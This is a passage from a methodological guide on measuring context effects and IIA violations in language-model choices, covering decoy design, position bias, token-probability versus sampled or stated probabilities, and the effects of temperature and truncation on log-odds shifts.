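Suppose the log-odds of X to Y are 0.40 with two bids, 0.25 with two bids and the extra passage, and −0.10 with three bids. Adding Z shifts the log-odds by −0.50 nats, but the extra passage alone shifts them by −0.15 nats. The remaining −0.35 nats is the effect of Z as an option.

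Rajput and colleagues ran a related control by sending between one and 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions in the same call. The average probability of the correct label changed by less than 0.0006 in every condition. This shows that text elsewhere in the call does not affect Jev's choice. However, Jev may process each question separately, so the result is weaker evidence about text within the question, and it does not apply to a chatbot that reads the whole prompt as one passage.

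They also replaced the option names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the original wording into a description. The shifts were at least as large as before, so the words used as names could not explain them.

### Comparing two options with three, or three with three

The most direct design compares choices from the pair with choices from a menu of three. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) used this design in an early test of language models. The options were products such as phones and cars, described by price and quality. The third option, a decoy, was worse than the target but not worse than the competitor. It differed from the target by 25% or 50% in price, by 10 to 20 points in quality, or by both. The researchers used every option order and calculated the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it.

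That score does not directly test IIA, because the decoy can take choices from both focal options. If the shares go from 50% and 50% to 45%, 45% and 10%, the target's score is −0.05 even though its odds against the competitor are unchanged. A positive score means the target's share rose, which violates regularity.

The pair-against-triplet design also changes the number of options, the labels and the instruction. A two-triplet design avoids this by comparing two menus that both contain X and Y, one with a decoy meant to help X and the other with a decoy meant to help Y. Under IIA, the odds of X to Y are the same in both menus.

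Suppose the model picks X 55% of the time, Y 35% and the decoy 10% when the decoy is meant to help X. When the decoy is meant to help Y, the model picks X and Y 45% of the time each and the decoy 10%. The log-odds of X to Y are 0.45 in the first menu and 0 in the second, a difference of 0.45 nats. Rath and colleagues report the equivalent result as the share of X and Y choices that go to the target, the option the decoy is meant to help, averaged over the two menus. Here the shares are 61% and 50%, which average 56%, compared with 50% if there were no context effect.

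The drawback is that this design has no menu with only X and Y, so it cannot show which decoy caused the difference. If the model would split 50 to 50 between X and Y alone, the first decoy caused the whole difference, but if it would split 61 to 39, the second did. The design also cannot test regularity, and it misses any effect that the two decoys share. If adding any third bid raised the log-odds of X over Y by 0.5 nats, both menus would shift by the same amount and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

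Itzhak and colleagues' results for Flan-T5, an early Google model, may be an example. The target's share rose by 20 points when the target was the cheaper product and fell by 18 points when it was the more expensive one, so the average change was almost zero. Adding any third product may have pushed the model towards the cheaper option, though the fall could also reflect the model choosing the decoy itself.

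Running the pair and both triplets avoids most of these problems. Hasan and colleagues did this with people, assigning 297 participants to pairs and 1,996 to triplets. To limit the influence of earlier answers on later ones, they asked each participant only 12 questions and put a quiz on state capitals in the middle. A researcher testing a language model can instead start a new conversation for every question.

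### Balancing order and labels

Adding a third option can change the positions and labels of the focal options. If Z goes between X and Y, Y moves from second place to third and from label B to label C. The instruction also changes, because the wording of Buchanan and Foster's prompt for pairs ("two options" and "A or B only") doesn't fit a menu of three. A researcher can keep the instruction constant by adding a third line, "C: no bid received", to the smaller menu, but then has to check how often the model picks that line.

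Models differ in which positions they favour. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same portfolio under both labels, six of seven open-weight models preferred the first. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that listing a product first in a menu of three lowered its chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points across six models, although the smallest effect, for Claude Sonnet 4, was not significant. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that some models prefer the first option and others the last. A position preference measured with one model or menu length therefore cannot safely be used to correct results from another.

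For pairs, Buchanan and Foster remove the position effect by asking each question twice, with the options swapped the second time. The gap is the log-odds of label A to label B. The corrected preference is

½ × (gap − mirrored gap)

Suppose the gap is 1.1 when X is under A, and 0.5 when Y is under A. The model favours label A both times. Half the difference between the gaps is 0.3, which is the preference for X over Y. Half their sum is 0.8, which is the advantage of label A. The correction works because swapping the options reverses the preference but leaves the label's advantage unchanged.

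With three options, each position in the menu can give a different advantage. Suppose the first, second and third positions give advantages of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 nats, and the model still prefers X to Y by 0.3 nats, whether or not Z is on the menu.

| Order | Advantage of X's place over Y's | Measured log-odds of X to Y |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Y, X, Z | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| X, Z, Y | 0.9 | 1.2 |
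| Y, Z, X | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Z, Y, X | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.3 |

Reversing the whole list is not enough. The orders X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X average 0.55, because Y is in the middle of both. Swapping only X and Y while keeping Z last gives 0.3, but the result then applies only to menus where the new option comes last.

Three rotations (X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y) put each option in each position once and also average 0.3. But X comes before Y in two of the three, so if the model also adds 0.6 nats to whichever of X and Y comes first, the average rises to 0.5. Using all six orders balances position, the order of X and Y, and which options are adjacent.

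Offering identical options is a useful check because any preference between them must come from position or label. Buchanan and Foster score the result from 0 to 1, where 1 means that both labels are equally likely. A gap of 0.8 nats scores 0.62. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest of their models, at 0.84, and several others scored zero after rounding. Identical options show how strong the effect can be, but the result can't be used to correct other menus because a label's advantage varied with the portfolios on offer.

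Position also matters most for near-even pairs, which make the best focal pairs. Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model preferred the same label after they swapped the options. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally attractive.

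Balancing the order of the options can hide position bias. If a model always answers B, it picks each option in exactly half of the prompts and appears indifferent. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, asked nine models about 18 dilemmas, 20 times in each order. For 61% of the dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same letter in a majority of runs in both orders. A model answering at random would do so for about 34%.

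Such a pair is useless for a test based on sampled answers. If the gaps are 8.3 and 7.7 nats, the corrected preference is 0.3 nats, which researchers can measure from token probabilities. But sampled answers would almost all be A in both orders, so they would show no preference. When selecting pairs, researchers should therefore check the split within each order as well as the overall split.

Letting the model reason first does not reliably reduce the position effect. For Claude Opus 4.8, Won and colleagues found that the share of dilemmas where the model chose the same letter in both orders was 61% through a subscription command-line program, 39% through the standard programming interface, and 22% with reasoning switched on. But in four smaller models, Buchanan and Foster found that asking for an explanation first made the position effect stronger. Since the access method can also change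 results this much, it should be the same for every menu.

### Checking that the decoy is a decoy

A model may not recognise that a decoy's stated attributes make it worse than the target. The simplest check is to offer the model only the target and decoy, in both orders. Buchanan and Foster ran this kind of check with portfolios, and all twelve models favoured the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk every time. Running a separate check is better than discarding cases in which the model chose the decoy from the larger menu, since those choices are part of the result.

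Rath and colleagues argue that a decoy should also be checked against the competitor. In their example, people choose the larger of two rectangles. The target is 10 units wide and 5 high, and the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high. A decoy 10 wide and 4 high is shorter than the target and no wider, but it is wider than the competitor. It still loses to both because its area is 40 square units and each of the others is 50. The researchers recommend decoys that clearly lose to the target but are chosen about half the time against the competitor.

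They tested this with star-shaped figures. When comparing two figures at a time, people picked the better one more often if the pair was target and decoy than if it was competitor and decoy. The difference was 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles. With three figures arranged in a triangle, the target's average share was 53.7% for stars, while rectangles showed no overall effect.

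This recommendation creates a problem for a test of IIA. Suppose a model chooses evenly between X and Y and between Y and the decoy, but picks X over the decoy 9 times out of 10. Under Luce's rule, the first two results mean that all three options have the same value, so the model should also choose evenly between X and the decoy. The pairwise results alone therefore contradict the rule, and keeping only decoys that pass both checks would select cases in which IIA has already failed. For a fair test, the researcher can require the target, X, to beat the decoy and record how the competitor, Y, does against it.

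### Varying the decoy's location

A decoy can be worse than the target on the target's stronger attribute, its weaker one, or both. If the target is X, with scores of 80 and 50, decoys of these three kinds could score 70 and 50, 80 and 40, and 70 and 40. All three have better quality than Y, so Y does not beat them on every attribute.

The decoy's distance from the target also matters, but studies disagree about how. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* found a strong effect on people's choices between gambles when the decoy was far from its nearest option, and no significant effect when it was close. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* describes an earlier experiment in which a decoy very similar to the target attracted monkeys to the target, while a more distant one shifted their choices toward the competitor. It reports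 the same reversal in some human studies. In *Combinations of low-level and high-level neural processes account for distinct patterns*, decoy effects did not differ significantly for people whose decoys were farther from the competitor.

The direction of the decoy's effect may also depend on why the decoy is worse. *Deviations of rational choice* gives the example of choosing between an orange and a fruit-flavoured candy bar. Adding a small clementine might draw attention to how fresh citrus fruit is and make the orange more appealing. Adding a clementine that is starting to go mouldy might instead be a reminder that fruit spoils, which would make the candy bar more appealing.

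The order of the options can have a similar influence. Hasan and colleagues describe a reanalysis of an experiment in which people judged shapes. Averaged over all six orders, the decoy slightly helped the target. It helped the target strongly in three orders and had little or no effect in one. In the other two, where the competitor was between the target and the decoy, it strongly helped the competitor. In their own experiment with consumer products, separating the target from the decoy weakened the attraction effect but did not reverse it.

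Finding no shift with a single decoy is weak evidence for IIA. A stronger test places decoys at several distances and in several directions from each focal option, with the locations fixed in advance, and reports the shift for each location and order as well as the average.

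## Reading the choice: token probabilities, repeated samples or stated probabilities

After building its menus, the firm has to measure how likely the model is to pick each bid. It can read the probability that the model assigns to each answer label, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state its probabilities. The three methods can give very different numbers for the same model and menu.

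### Reading token probabilities

For a model that exposes its token probabilities, the procedure has five steps.

1. Force a one-token answer. Buchanan and Foster end their prompt with the words "I choose Option". For open-weight models, they put these words at the start of the model's reply, so that a label should come next.
2. Add up the variants of each label. Some vocabularies contain both "A" and " A", with a leading space, as separate tokens.
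3. Record how much probability falls outside the menu.
4. Divide each label's probability by the total for all the labels, so that the shares add up to one.
5. Take the natural logarithm of the focal pair's ratio.

Suppose bid X is labelled A and bid Y is labelled B. The model assigns probability 0.42 to "A", 0.06 to " A", 0.24 to "B", 0.08 to " B" and the remaining 0.20 to other tokens. The totals are 0.48 for X and 0.32 for Y, which become 60% and 40% after the fourth step. The log-odds of X over Y are ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats.

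A researcher who ignored the variants with a space would get ln(0.42/0.24), or 0.56 nats. This error can differ between menus. If the larger menu left both totals unchanged but moved all of each label's probability to the variant without a space, the researcher would see the log-odds fall from 0.56 to 0.41 and report a shift that doesn't exist. The end of the prompt affects which variant is likely. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares two ways of tokenising the space before the label, which differ only in the prompt's last line. Researchers should use the same one for every menu.

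The fourth step divides both probabilities by the same total, so it doesn't affect the log-odds, but it can change the result of a regularity test. Suppose A and B each have probability 0.40 in the smaller menu, with the other 0.20 on answers outside the menu. In the larger menu, A, B and C have 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A's raw probability rises from 0.40 to 0.45, which violates regularity, but its share of the valid answers falls from 50% to 45%, which doesn't. Reporting the outside probability for each menu lets readers check whether the fourth step changed the result.

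In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 put more than 99.9% of their probability on the labels, while Llama 3.1 8B put 90% there and Llama 3.1 70B only 76%. Some models begin with formatting marks, such as an asterisk for bold type, before naming an option. The label probabilities leave out those answers, which may split differently between A and B.

Single letters are much easier to score than the options' names, which often take several tokens. A name's probability is the product of its first token's probability, its second token's probability given the first, and so on. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* that scoring 300 airport codes this way would take 300 to 900 passes through the model for each distribution.

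Scoring each option in a separate question can hide a violation because the model doesn't choose from a menu. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev one yes-or-no question per label instead of asking it to choose from the list. Adding options then shifted the ratio of the "yes" probabilities by at most 0.02 nats, whereas it shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.52 nats when Jev chose from a list. However, the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the list. A near-zero shift from separate questions is therefore weak evidence of how the same model chooses from a list.

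### What closed models expose

Access to token probabilities depends on the provider, the model and the date. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, while Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 offered nothing comparable. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, could not get token scores or control the temperature for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. But Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, obtained token probabilities from GPT-5.2, so access can differ even between one company's models.

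A list of the top 5 or 20 tokens may leave out an option. *D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) treated missing options as having zero probability, since the five listed tokens already added up to nearly one. This barely changes an average of probabilities, but it makes the log-odds infinite. A missing token can't be more likely than the last one listed, so it is safer to use that token's probability as an upper limit. If A has a probability of 0.97 and the last listed token has 0.0001, the log-odds of A to a missing B are at least ln 9,700, or about 9.2 nats. If both menus give only lower limits like this, the shift in log-odds between them could have any size or sign.

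For near-even focal pairs, truncation should rarely matter. *MORABLES* found that GPT-4o's answer labels were consistently among the top 20 tokens. Truncation is more likely to affect a decoy or an option to refuse. Sun and Zhang let GPT-4o choose between two brands of nappies or "neither". The model never chose "neither" in 16,000 answers, and the top-20 lists contained no probability for it, so these results can't put an upper limit on the odds against that option.

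Rounding also loses information. Jev returns probabilities in steps of 0.01, and a third of the values in Rajput and colleagues' pilot were exactly zero. The researchers added 0.005 to both probabilities before taking the logarithm. A change from 50/50 to 51/49 then moves the log-odds by 0.04 nats, but a change from 99/1 to 100/0 moves them by 1.1 nats. The log-odds cannot exceed 5.3 nats in either direction. Doubling the added amount did not change any of the study's conclusions. This check is worth repeating wherever a provider rounds its output.

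### When the first token is not the answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that the most likely label at the first token often disagreed with the answer the model went on to write. They put 414 opinion questions to six open-weight models, with the options in ten different orders. The label and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, the disagreement ranged from 51.4% for Llama 2 7B to 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B.

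The disagreement had several causes. Models opened with words such as "Sure", and they refused many opinion questions even when one option's label was more probable than the others. The prompt could also influence the first token. After seeing a sample question that ended with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B gave C the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time. With an instruction to start with a single letter, the figure was 32%. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options. In an IIA test, such a sample answer could affect only the larger menu, because a menu of two has no option C.

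*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that first-token probabilities and written answers disagreed at rates from 10.2% for Mistral 7B to 56.8% for Gemma 7B. Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so its label was the third token, and Llama 2 began with a space. Reading the probabilities at the label's position gave slightly more stable results than reading them at the first token. For the models with high disagreement rates, the written answers were still more consistent than either when the options changed places.

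These figures come from old models, and newer ones follow a request for a single label much more reliably, as Buchanan and Foster's results show. The first token can still mislead when the answer format is unrestricted. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 99.5% on grade-school maths problems, but it solved them about as often when researchers forced it to start with a less likely one. A highly predictable first token may therefore reflect a habit of phrasing and carry little information about the answer.

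Gu and colleagues also compared token probabilities with actual output by asking eight models to write lists of hundreds of numbers drawn from a given distribution, such as one in which 70% of the numbers are twos. Averaged over a whole list, the token probabilities closely matched the frequencies of the numbers, with an average gap of at most 0.04 per number. But at each step, models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave nearly all the probability to a single number, which varied from step to step. Anyone who looked at the probabilities for only one step would have wrongly concluded that the model always gave the same answer. This is one more reason to start a new conversation for each choice.

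### Counting repeated answers

When token probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can send the same prompt many times and count the answers. At temperature 1, with no tokens excluded from sampling, the share of each answer estimates the model's probability of giving it. The samples also include refusals and other invalid replies. In Buchanan and Foster's samples, about 3% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers and 4% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's were not valid labels.

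Repeated sampling requires many model calls. If each menu yields n answers that are either X or Y, and p is X's share of them, the variance of the log-odds shift is about 2/(n × p × (1 − p)), twice the variance of the log-odds for a single menu.

Researchers usually test at the 5% level, which means that they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no shift. They also often aim for 80% power, so that a real shift of the chosen size gives a significant result four times out of five. Together these require the shift to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For a shift of d nats, the number of answers per menu is therefore

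n = 2 × 2.80² / (d² × p × (1 − p))

| Shift to detect (nats) | X and Y at 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% | 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,280 | 7,480 | 17,440 |
| 0.3 | 700 | 830 | 1,940 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 300 | 700 |

The table counts only answers of X or Y. If 20% of the answers to the larger menu are Z and another 4% are unusable, it takes about 920 calls to get 700 answers that count.

A preference for one label further increases the number of answers needed, even if the model is indifferent between the bids. If label A has an advantage of 2 nats, the bid under A gets 88% of the answers in each order. Balancing the two orders brings the overall split back to 50/50, but the precision depends on the split within each order, so detecting a shift of 0.3 nats takes about 1,660 answers per menu instead of 700.

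Sampling also can't measure very lopsided odds. If the model picks X in all 100 answers, the estimated log-odds are infinite. The true share of Y could be anything up to about 3%, at 95% confidence, so the data show only that the log-odds are at least 3.5 nats. Huang and colleagues had this problem when they asked Llama 3.3 70B to name one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At temperature 0.2, it chose Chicago O'Hare in all 300 calls. At temperature 1, it chose O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway 3%, and never named any of the other airports on the list. Estimating the odds between two of those other airports would take many more calls at the same setting.

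### Reading the probability inside a longer answer

Counting answers discards information, because an answer of X counts the same whether the model gave X a probability of 51% or 99%. Sun and Zhang recover this information without restricting the model to a one-token reply. They find the first token that settles the choice, which they call the pivot token. In a reply that begins "I would choose Pampers", the pivot token is the first token of the brand name. They then divide each option's probability at that point by the total for all the options and call the result "model belief", though they take no position on whether models have beliefs.

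The words before the pivot token vary between runs, so the model belief b varies too. In each run, b is the probability that the model picks option X given the words already written, so averaging b over all possible openings gives the overall probability of picking X. The proof requires sampling at temperature 1, because other settings change how often each opening occurs.

The average of b is also less noisy than the share of answers. For a single run,

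variance of the choice = variance of b + average of b × (1 − b)

Suppose half the runs open in a way that gives X a probability b of 0.8, and half in a way that gives it 0.6. The overall probability of X is 0.7, so a single choice has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while b has a variance of 0.01. Reading b from one run therefore estimates the overall probability as precisely as counting the choices from 21 runs.

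To measure how many runs model belief saves in practice, Sun and Zhang kept Huggies at 30 cents and varied the price of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents, running GPT-4o 1,000 times at each price. The average variance of a choice was 24 times that of the model belief. They then used random subsets of the runs to estimate how strongly price affected the choice. To come within 10% of the full-sample estimate with 95% probability, they needed 5 runs per price with model belief and 93 with counted choices. To come within 5%, they needed 16 and 383. With GPT-5.2, model belief reduced the number of runs needed about sixfold.

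The study did not measure log-odds shifts between menus, so these ratios are only a rough guide for an IIA test. If they carried over, a twentyfold reduction would cut the 700 answers needed to detect a shift of 0.3 nats to about 35 runs, and a sixfold reduction would cut them to about 120. A short pilot can estimate both variances and show which ratio is closer.

Forcing a one-word reply makes the calculation even simpler. The pivot token always comes first, after the same text, so one call gives the full distribution, apart from any variation between identical calls. But when Sun and Zhang tried this, the model's choices changed. Its share of Pampers fell more sharply with price and stayed near 0% or 100% over more of the price range. A log-odds shift measured with forced answers may therefore not hold for free ones, or vice versa. The firm should test forced answers if its software accepts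 only a letter, and written recommendations if its staff read those.

### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons before answering, its choice probability is an average over all the reasoning traces it might write, but the answer token's probability depends only on the trace it has just written. After a trace arguing that bid X is better, the model may give X a probability of 99.9%. After another trace for the same menu, it might favour Y just as strongly.

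Suppose 70% of traces lead to a probability of 0.999 for X and 30% to 0.001. The overall probability of X is about 0.70, with log-odds of 0.85 nats. A researcher who reads one trace will report log-odds of either 6.9 or −6.9. Averaging the log-odds over many traces doesn't fix this, because it gives 0.7 × 6.9 − 0.3 × 6.9, or about 2.8 nats. The researcher should instead average the probabilities over traces and then convert the result to log-odds.

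Token probabilities also save almost nothing here. The average of b × (1 − b) is about 0.001, compared with a total variance of 0.21, so reading the token is barely more precise than counting the answer. What matters is the number of traces. If a researcher draws m traces and samples k answers after each, the variance of the estimated probability is

(variance of b) / m + (average of b × (1 − b)) / (m × k)

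Raising k shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny, so a thousand answers sampled after one trace give about as much information as one answer. The sample sizes in the table above therefore refer to complete runs, each with new reasoning, and the compute required rises with the length of the reasoning.

Sun and Zhang also point out that providers may hide the reasoning and return only the final answer. They add that a model that compares the options in its written reasoning mentions each of them several times, which makes it hard to tell where it decided. Asking for the decision first would put it in a known position, but could miss the points in the reasoning where the choice might have gone the other way.

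Sun and colleagues tested reasoning models in 2026 with a different kind of context. Their 12 models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, after a cue that framed the purchase as either a treat or a routine need. The study shows whether reasoning makes choices less sensitive to context, but it does not test IIA because the menu stayed the same. In the four Qwen 3 models that answered with and without reasoning, reasoning did not reduce the effect of the cues on choices, and it significantly increased the effect for the 8B and 14B models.

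In reasoning mode, each model answered each question once, at temperature 0.6. One trace per question is enough to estimate an average over thousands of questions, but not the odds for a particular menu, because one answer can't show whether the split was 55% to 45% or 99% to 1%. An IIA test of one supplier decision needs hundreds of traces for that decision. A test of the average effect across many decisions can spread the same number of traces over more menus, but it measures a change in pooled shares, which can differ from the average log-odds shift.

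### Asking the model for its probabilities

A researcher can also ask the model how likely it is to choose each option. This works with any model that can write numbers, and one call returns a full distribution. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) prompted several GPT models for choice probabilities and found similarity, attraction, compromise and repulsion effects, though the pattern differed in some respects from that in people. When asked instead for suggestions and lists of pros and cons, the models also gave answers that changed with the context.

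This is evidence that context affects the probabilities that models state. It may not affect their choices in the same way, because stated probabilities can be far from actual behaviour. When Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o for percentages in the same nappy experiment, its stated probability of buying Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% at every price. In its actual choices, it almost always bought Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies, and only about half the time when they cost 34 cents. A test based on the stated probabilities would have missed most of the effect of price, and it might also miss an effect of the menu.

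Huang and colleagues again found that the stated probabilities were much more spread out than the choices in the airport task. Repeated sampling gave one or two destinations, while a single stated distribution covered about 35, with the top five having 58% of the probability at temperature 0.2 and 46% at temperature 1. The researchers interpreted the single choices as the model's best guess and the stated distribution as its beliefs about all the outcomes. Under that interpretation, both can be right, because someone who thinks that 20% of travellers go to Chicago, more than to any other city, will name Chicago every time when asked for one destination.

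On the same reading, the two methods measure different things. A stated distribution suits a study of a model's estimate of how a group of travellers would split, but it doesn't predict what a booking agent built on the model would do, which in this case is to pick O'Hare almost every time.

Stated probabilities also introduce distortions into an IIA test. If a model rounds to the nearest 5%, the smallest change it can report from an even split is to 55% and 45%, which shifts the log-odds by 0.20 nats. Moving from 90% and 10% to 95% and 5% shifts them by 0.75 nats. The figures must also add up to 100%, which can change the log-odds when an option is added. Suppose the model states 90% and 10% for two bids, then takes five points from each to make room for a third, giving 85%, 5% and 10%. The log-odds of the focal pair rise by 0.64 nats, though the model may only have used the simplest arithmetic.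 Asking for figures to one decimal place would reduce the rounding error but not the distortion from making the figures add up to 100%.

### Matching the method to the claim

The claim determines which behaviour the researcher has to measure.

| Claim is about | Method | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model that answers with one label | Token probabilities | Record the probability outside the menu |
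| A closed model that answers with one label | Repeated answers, or token probabilities where available | Count refusals, and treat missing tokens as limits |
| A model that answers in sentences without reasoning first | Probabilities at the pivot token, averaged over runs | Sample at temperature 1 |
| A model that reasons first | Repeated complete runs | Count each trace once |
| How a model describes a group's choices, or percentages shown to users | Stated probabilities | Don't treat them as the model's own choice rates |

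The method should be the same for both menus. Comparing token probabilities from the pair with sampled shares from the trio would mix any effect of the added option with the difference between the two methods.

Where a provider offers both token probabilities and ordinary answers, a small check can show whether they agree. If the token probabilities put X at 60% of the valid answers, then X should make up 55% to 65% of 400 sampled answers in about 19 checks out of 20. A result of 75% would suggest an overlooked label variant, the wrong token position or a sampling setting that removes unlikely tokens. The check should cover both the smaller and larger menus, because an error in only one of them looks like an IIA violation.

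## Setting the temperature and comparing models of different sharpness

The size of a log-odds shift depends on the temperature. With the same model and the same two prompts, adding bid Z might move the log-odds of X to Y by 0.3 nats at temperature 1 and by 1.2 nats at temperature 0.25. Models also differ in sharpness, meaning how many nats of preference they attach to a given difference between two options. A sharper model can show a larger shift for the same reason that a model at a lower temperature does, which makes it harder to rank models by how badly they violate IIA.

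### How temperature rescales a shift

For a one-token answer, the log-odds of X to Y at temperature τ are the gap between their scores divided by τ. If adding Z changes that gap by d, then

log-odds shift at temperature τ = d / τ

The shift at temperature τ is d / τ, where d is the shift at temperature 1, so halving the temperature doubles the shift. Changing from one positive temperature to another can't create or remove an IIA violation, because d / τ is zero only when d is zero.

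A researcher who has the probabilities at temperature 1 can compute those at another temperature τ without seeing the scores. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is enough to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to sum to one. For example, suppose X and Y have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the squares, 0.36 and 0.16, are rescaled to 69% and 31%.

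When a label has several token variants, the temperature adjustment has to come before adding up their probabilities. In the earlier example, "A" and " A" had probabilities of 0.42 and 0.06, and "B" and " B" had 0.24 and 0.08. The log-odds of the totals are 0.41 nats, which would give 0.81 nats at temperature 0.5. Squaring each token's probability first gives totals of 0.180 for A and 0.064 for B, so the correct log-odds are 1.03 nats.

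A test at temperature 0 can miss a large shift in scores and exaggerate a small one, because the model always gives the token with the highest score. Suppose adding Z cuts the score gap between X and Y from 2 to 1. At temperature 1, X's share of the X and Y answers falls from 88% to 73%, but at temperature 0 it is 100% with or without Z. Now suppose adding Z changes the gap from 0.1 to −0.1. At temperature 1, X's share falls only from 52% to 48%, but at temperature 0 it falls from 100% to zero.

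The rescaling applies to each prompt separately, and shares pooled over several prompts can behave very differently. Suppose label A has an advantage of 2 nats in both menus, and the model is indifferent between X and Y until adding Z, which it never chooses, makes it prefer X by 0.3 nats. At temperature 1, X gets 91% of the answers when it is under A and 15% when it is under B, an average of 53%. At temperature 0.25, the label determines almost every answer and the average is 50.05%. Lowering the temperature multiplies the shift within each prompt by four, to 1.2 nats, but reduces the shift in the pooled log-odds from 0.13 to 0.002 nats.

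Raising the temperature can help when the odds are too lopsided to measure by sampling. If the log-odds between two options are 6 nats at temperature 1, the model picks the weaker option about once in 400 answers. At temperature 3, the gap shrinks to 2 nats and the model picks the weaker option 12% of the time. Multiplying the measured log-odds by three recovers the original gap. This also triples the standard error, but the researcher still needs only about a fifth as many valid answers as at temperature 1 for the same precision.

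However, raising the temperature also makes every token outside the menu more likely. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on 36 prompts. At temperature 3, no model gave valid output more than 30% of the time, and at 5 almost none of the output was valid. If only 30% of answers are valid, most of the saving in the example disappears. Reading token probabilities at temperature 1 avoids this problem.

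### A regularity verdict can depend on the temperature

Regularity compares one option's share in two menus, and temperature changes both shares. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model's probabilities for X and Y are in the ratio 1.22 to 1 in the smaller menu, and those for X, Y and Z are in the ratio 1.65 to 1 to 0.6 in the larger menu. Raising each number in these ratios to the power 1/τ gives the relative shares at temperature τ.

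| Temperature | X's share, smaller menu | X's share, larger menu | Log-odds shift, X to Y (nats) | Regularity for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 42% | 0.15 | Holds |
| 1 | 55% | 51% | 0.30 | Holds |
| 0.5 | 60% | 67% | 0.60 | Violated |
| 0.25 | 69% | 87% | 1.21 | Violated |
| 0.1 | 88% | 99% | 3.02 | Violated |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Undefined | Holds |

The model violates IIA at every positive temperature in the table, but it violates regularity only below about 0.74. Adding Z has two effects on X: Z takes some of the answers, and X gains ground against Y. X's share rises when the second effect outweighs the first, which happens when

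log-odds shift > ln(1 + odds of Z to Y in the larger menu)

At temperature 1, the shift is 0.30 nats, which is less than the right-hand side of ln 1.6, or 0.47, so X loses share. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises the shift to 1.21 nats, cuts Z's share from 18% to under 2%, and lowers the right-hand side to 0.12, so the shift is now larger.

At very high temperatures, the valid answers are split almost equally among the labels. Adding Z then lowers X's share from about a half to about a third, whatever the model's preferences, so regularity always holds. A claim that a model satisfies regularity should therefore state the temperature. If the firm runs its supplier tool at 0.25, finding no violations at temperature 1 doesn't show whether an extra bid could raise a rival's chances in the tool.

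### Truncation

Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens before drawing one. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) traces the practice to the finding that very unlikely tokens can make generated text degenerate. In top-p sampling, the system keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability passes a threshold p, then rescales the probabilities within that set. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number, k, of the most likely tokens.

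Top-p can produce a violation even when the model's own probabilities obey Luce's rule exactly. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the model gives X 92% and Y 8% in the smaller menu. X passes the threshold alone, so the system never returns Y. Adding Z, with 5%, lowers X to 87.4% and Y to 7.6%. X no longer passes alone, so the system also keeps Y and returns it 8% of the time. This increase looks like a breach of regularity.

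Temperature can also change which tokens truncation removes. If X has 70% and Y 30%, a threshold of 0.9 keeps both at temperature 1. Cooling to 0.25 raises X to 97%, so a system that applies the temperature first will drop Y. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes a rule that avoids this by basing the cutoff on a steep drop between neighbouring scores, relative to the full range of scores. Dividing all the scores by τ leaves those relative drops unchanged, so the rule keeps the same tokens at every temperature. It could still keep Y in one menu and drop it in the other, since the two menus produce different scores.

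A researcher measuring the model itself should set top-p to 1 and disable every other cut-off, as Buchanan and Foster did. To measure what the firm's software will do, the researcher should use the software's own cut-offs and attribute any violation to the whole system.

### When the provider controls the settings

Many closed models no longer let users change sampling settings such as temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. They also reject requests that supply the start of the model's reply, so researchers cannot make the answer begin with "I choose Option". According to the guide, temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models.

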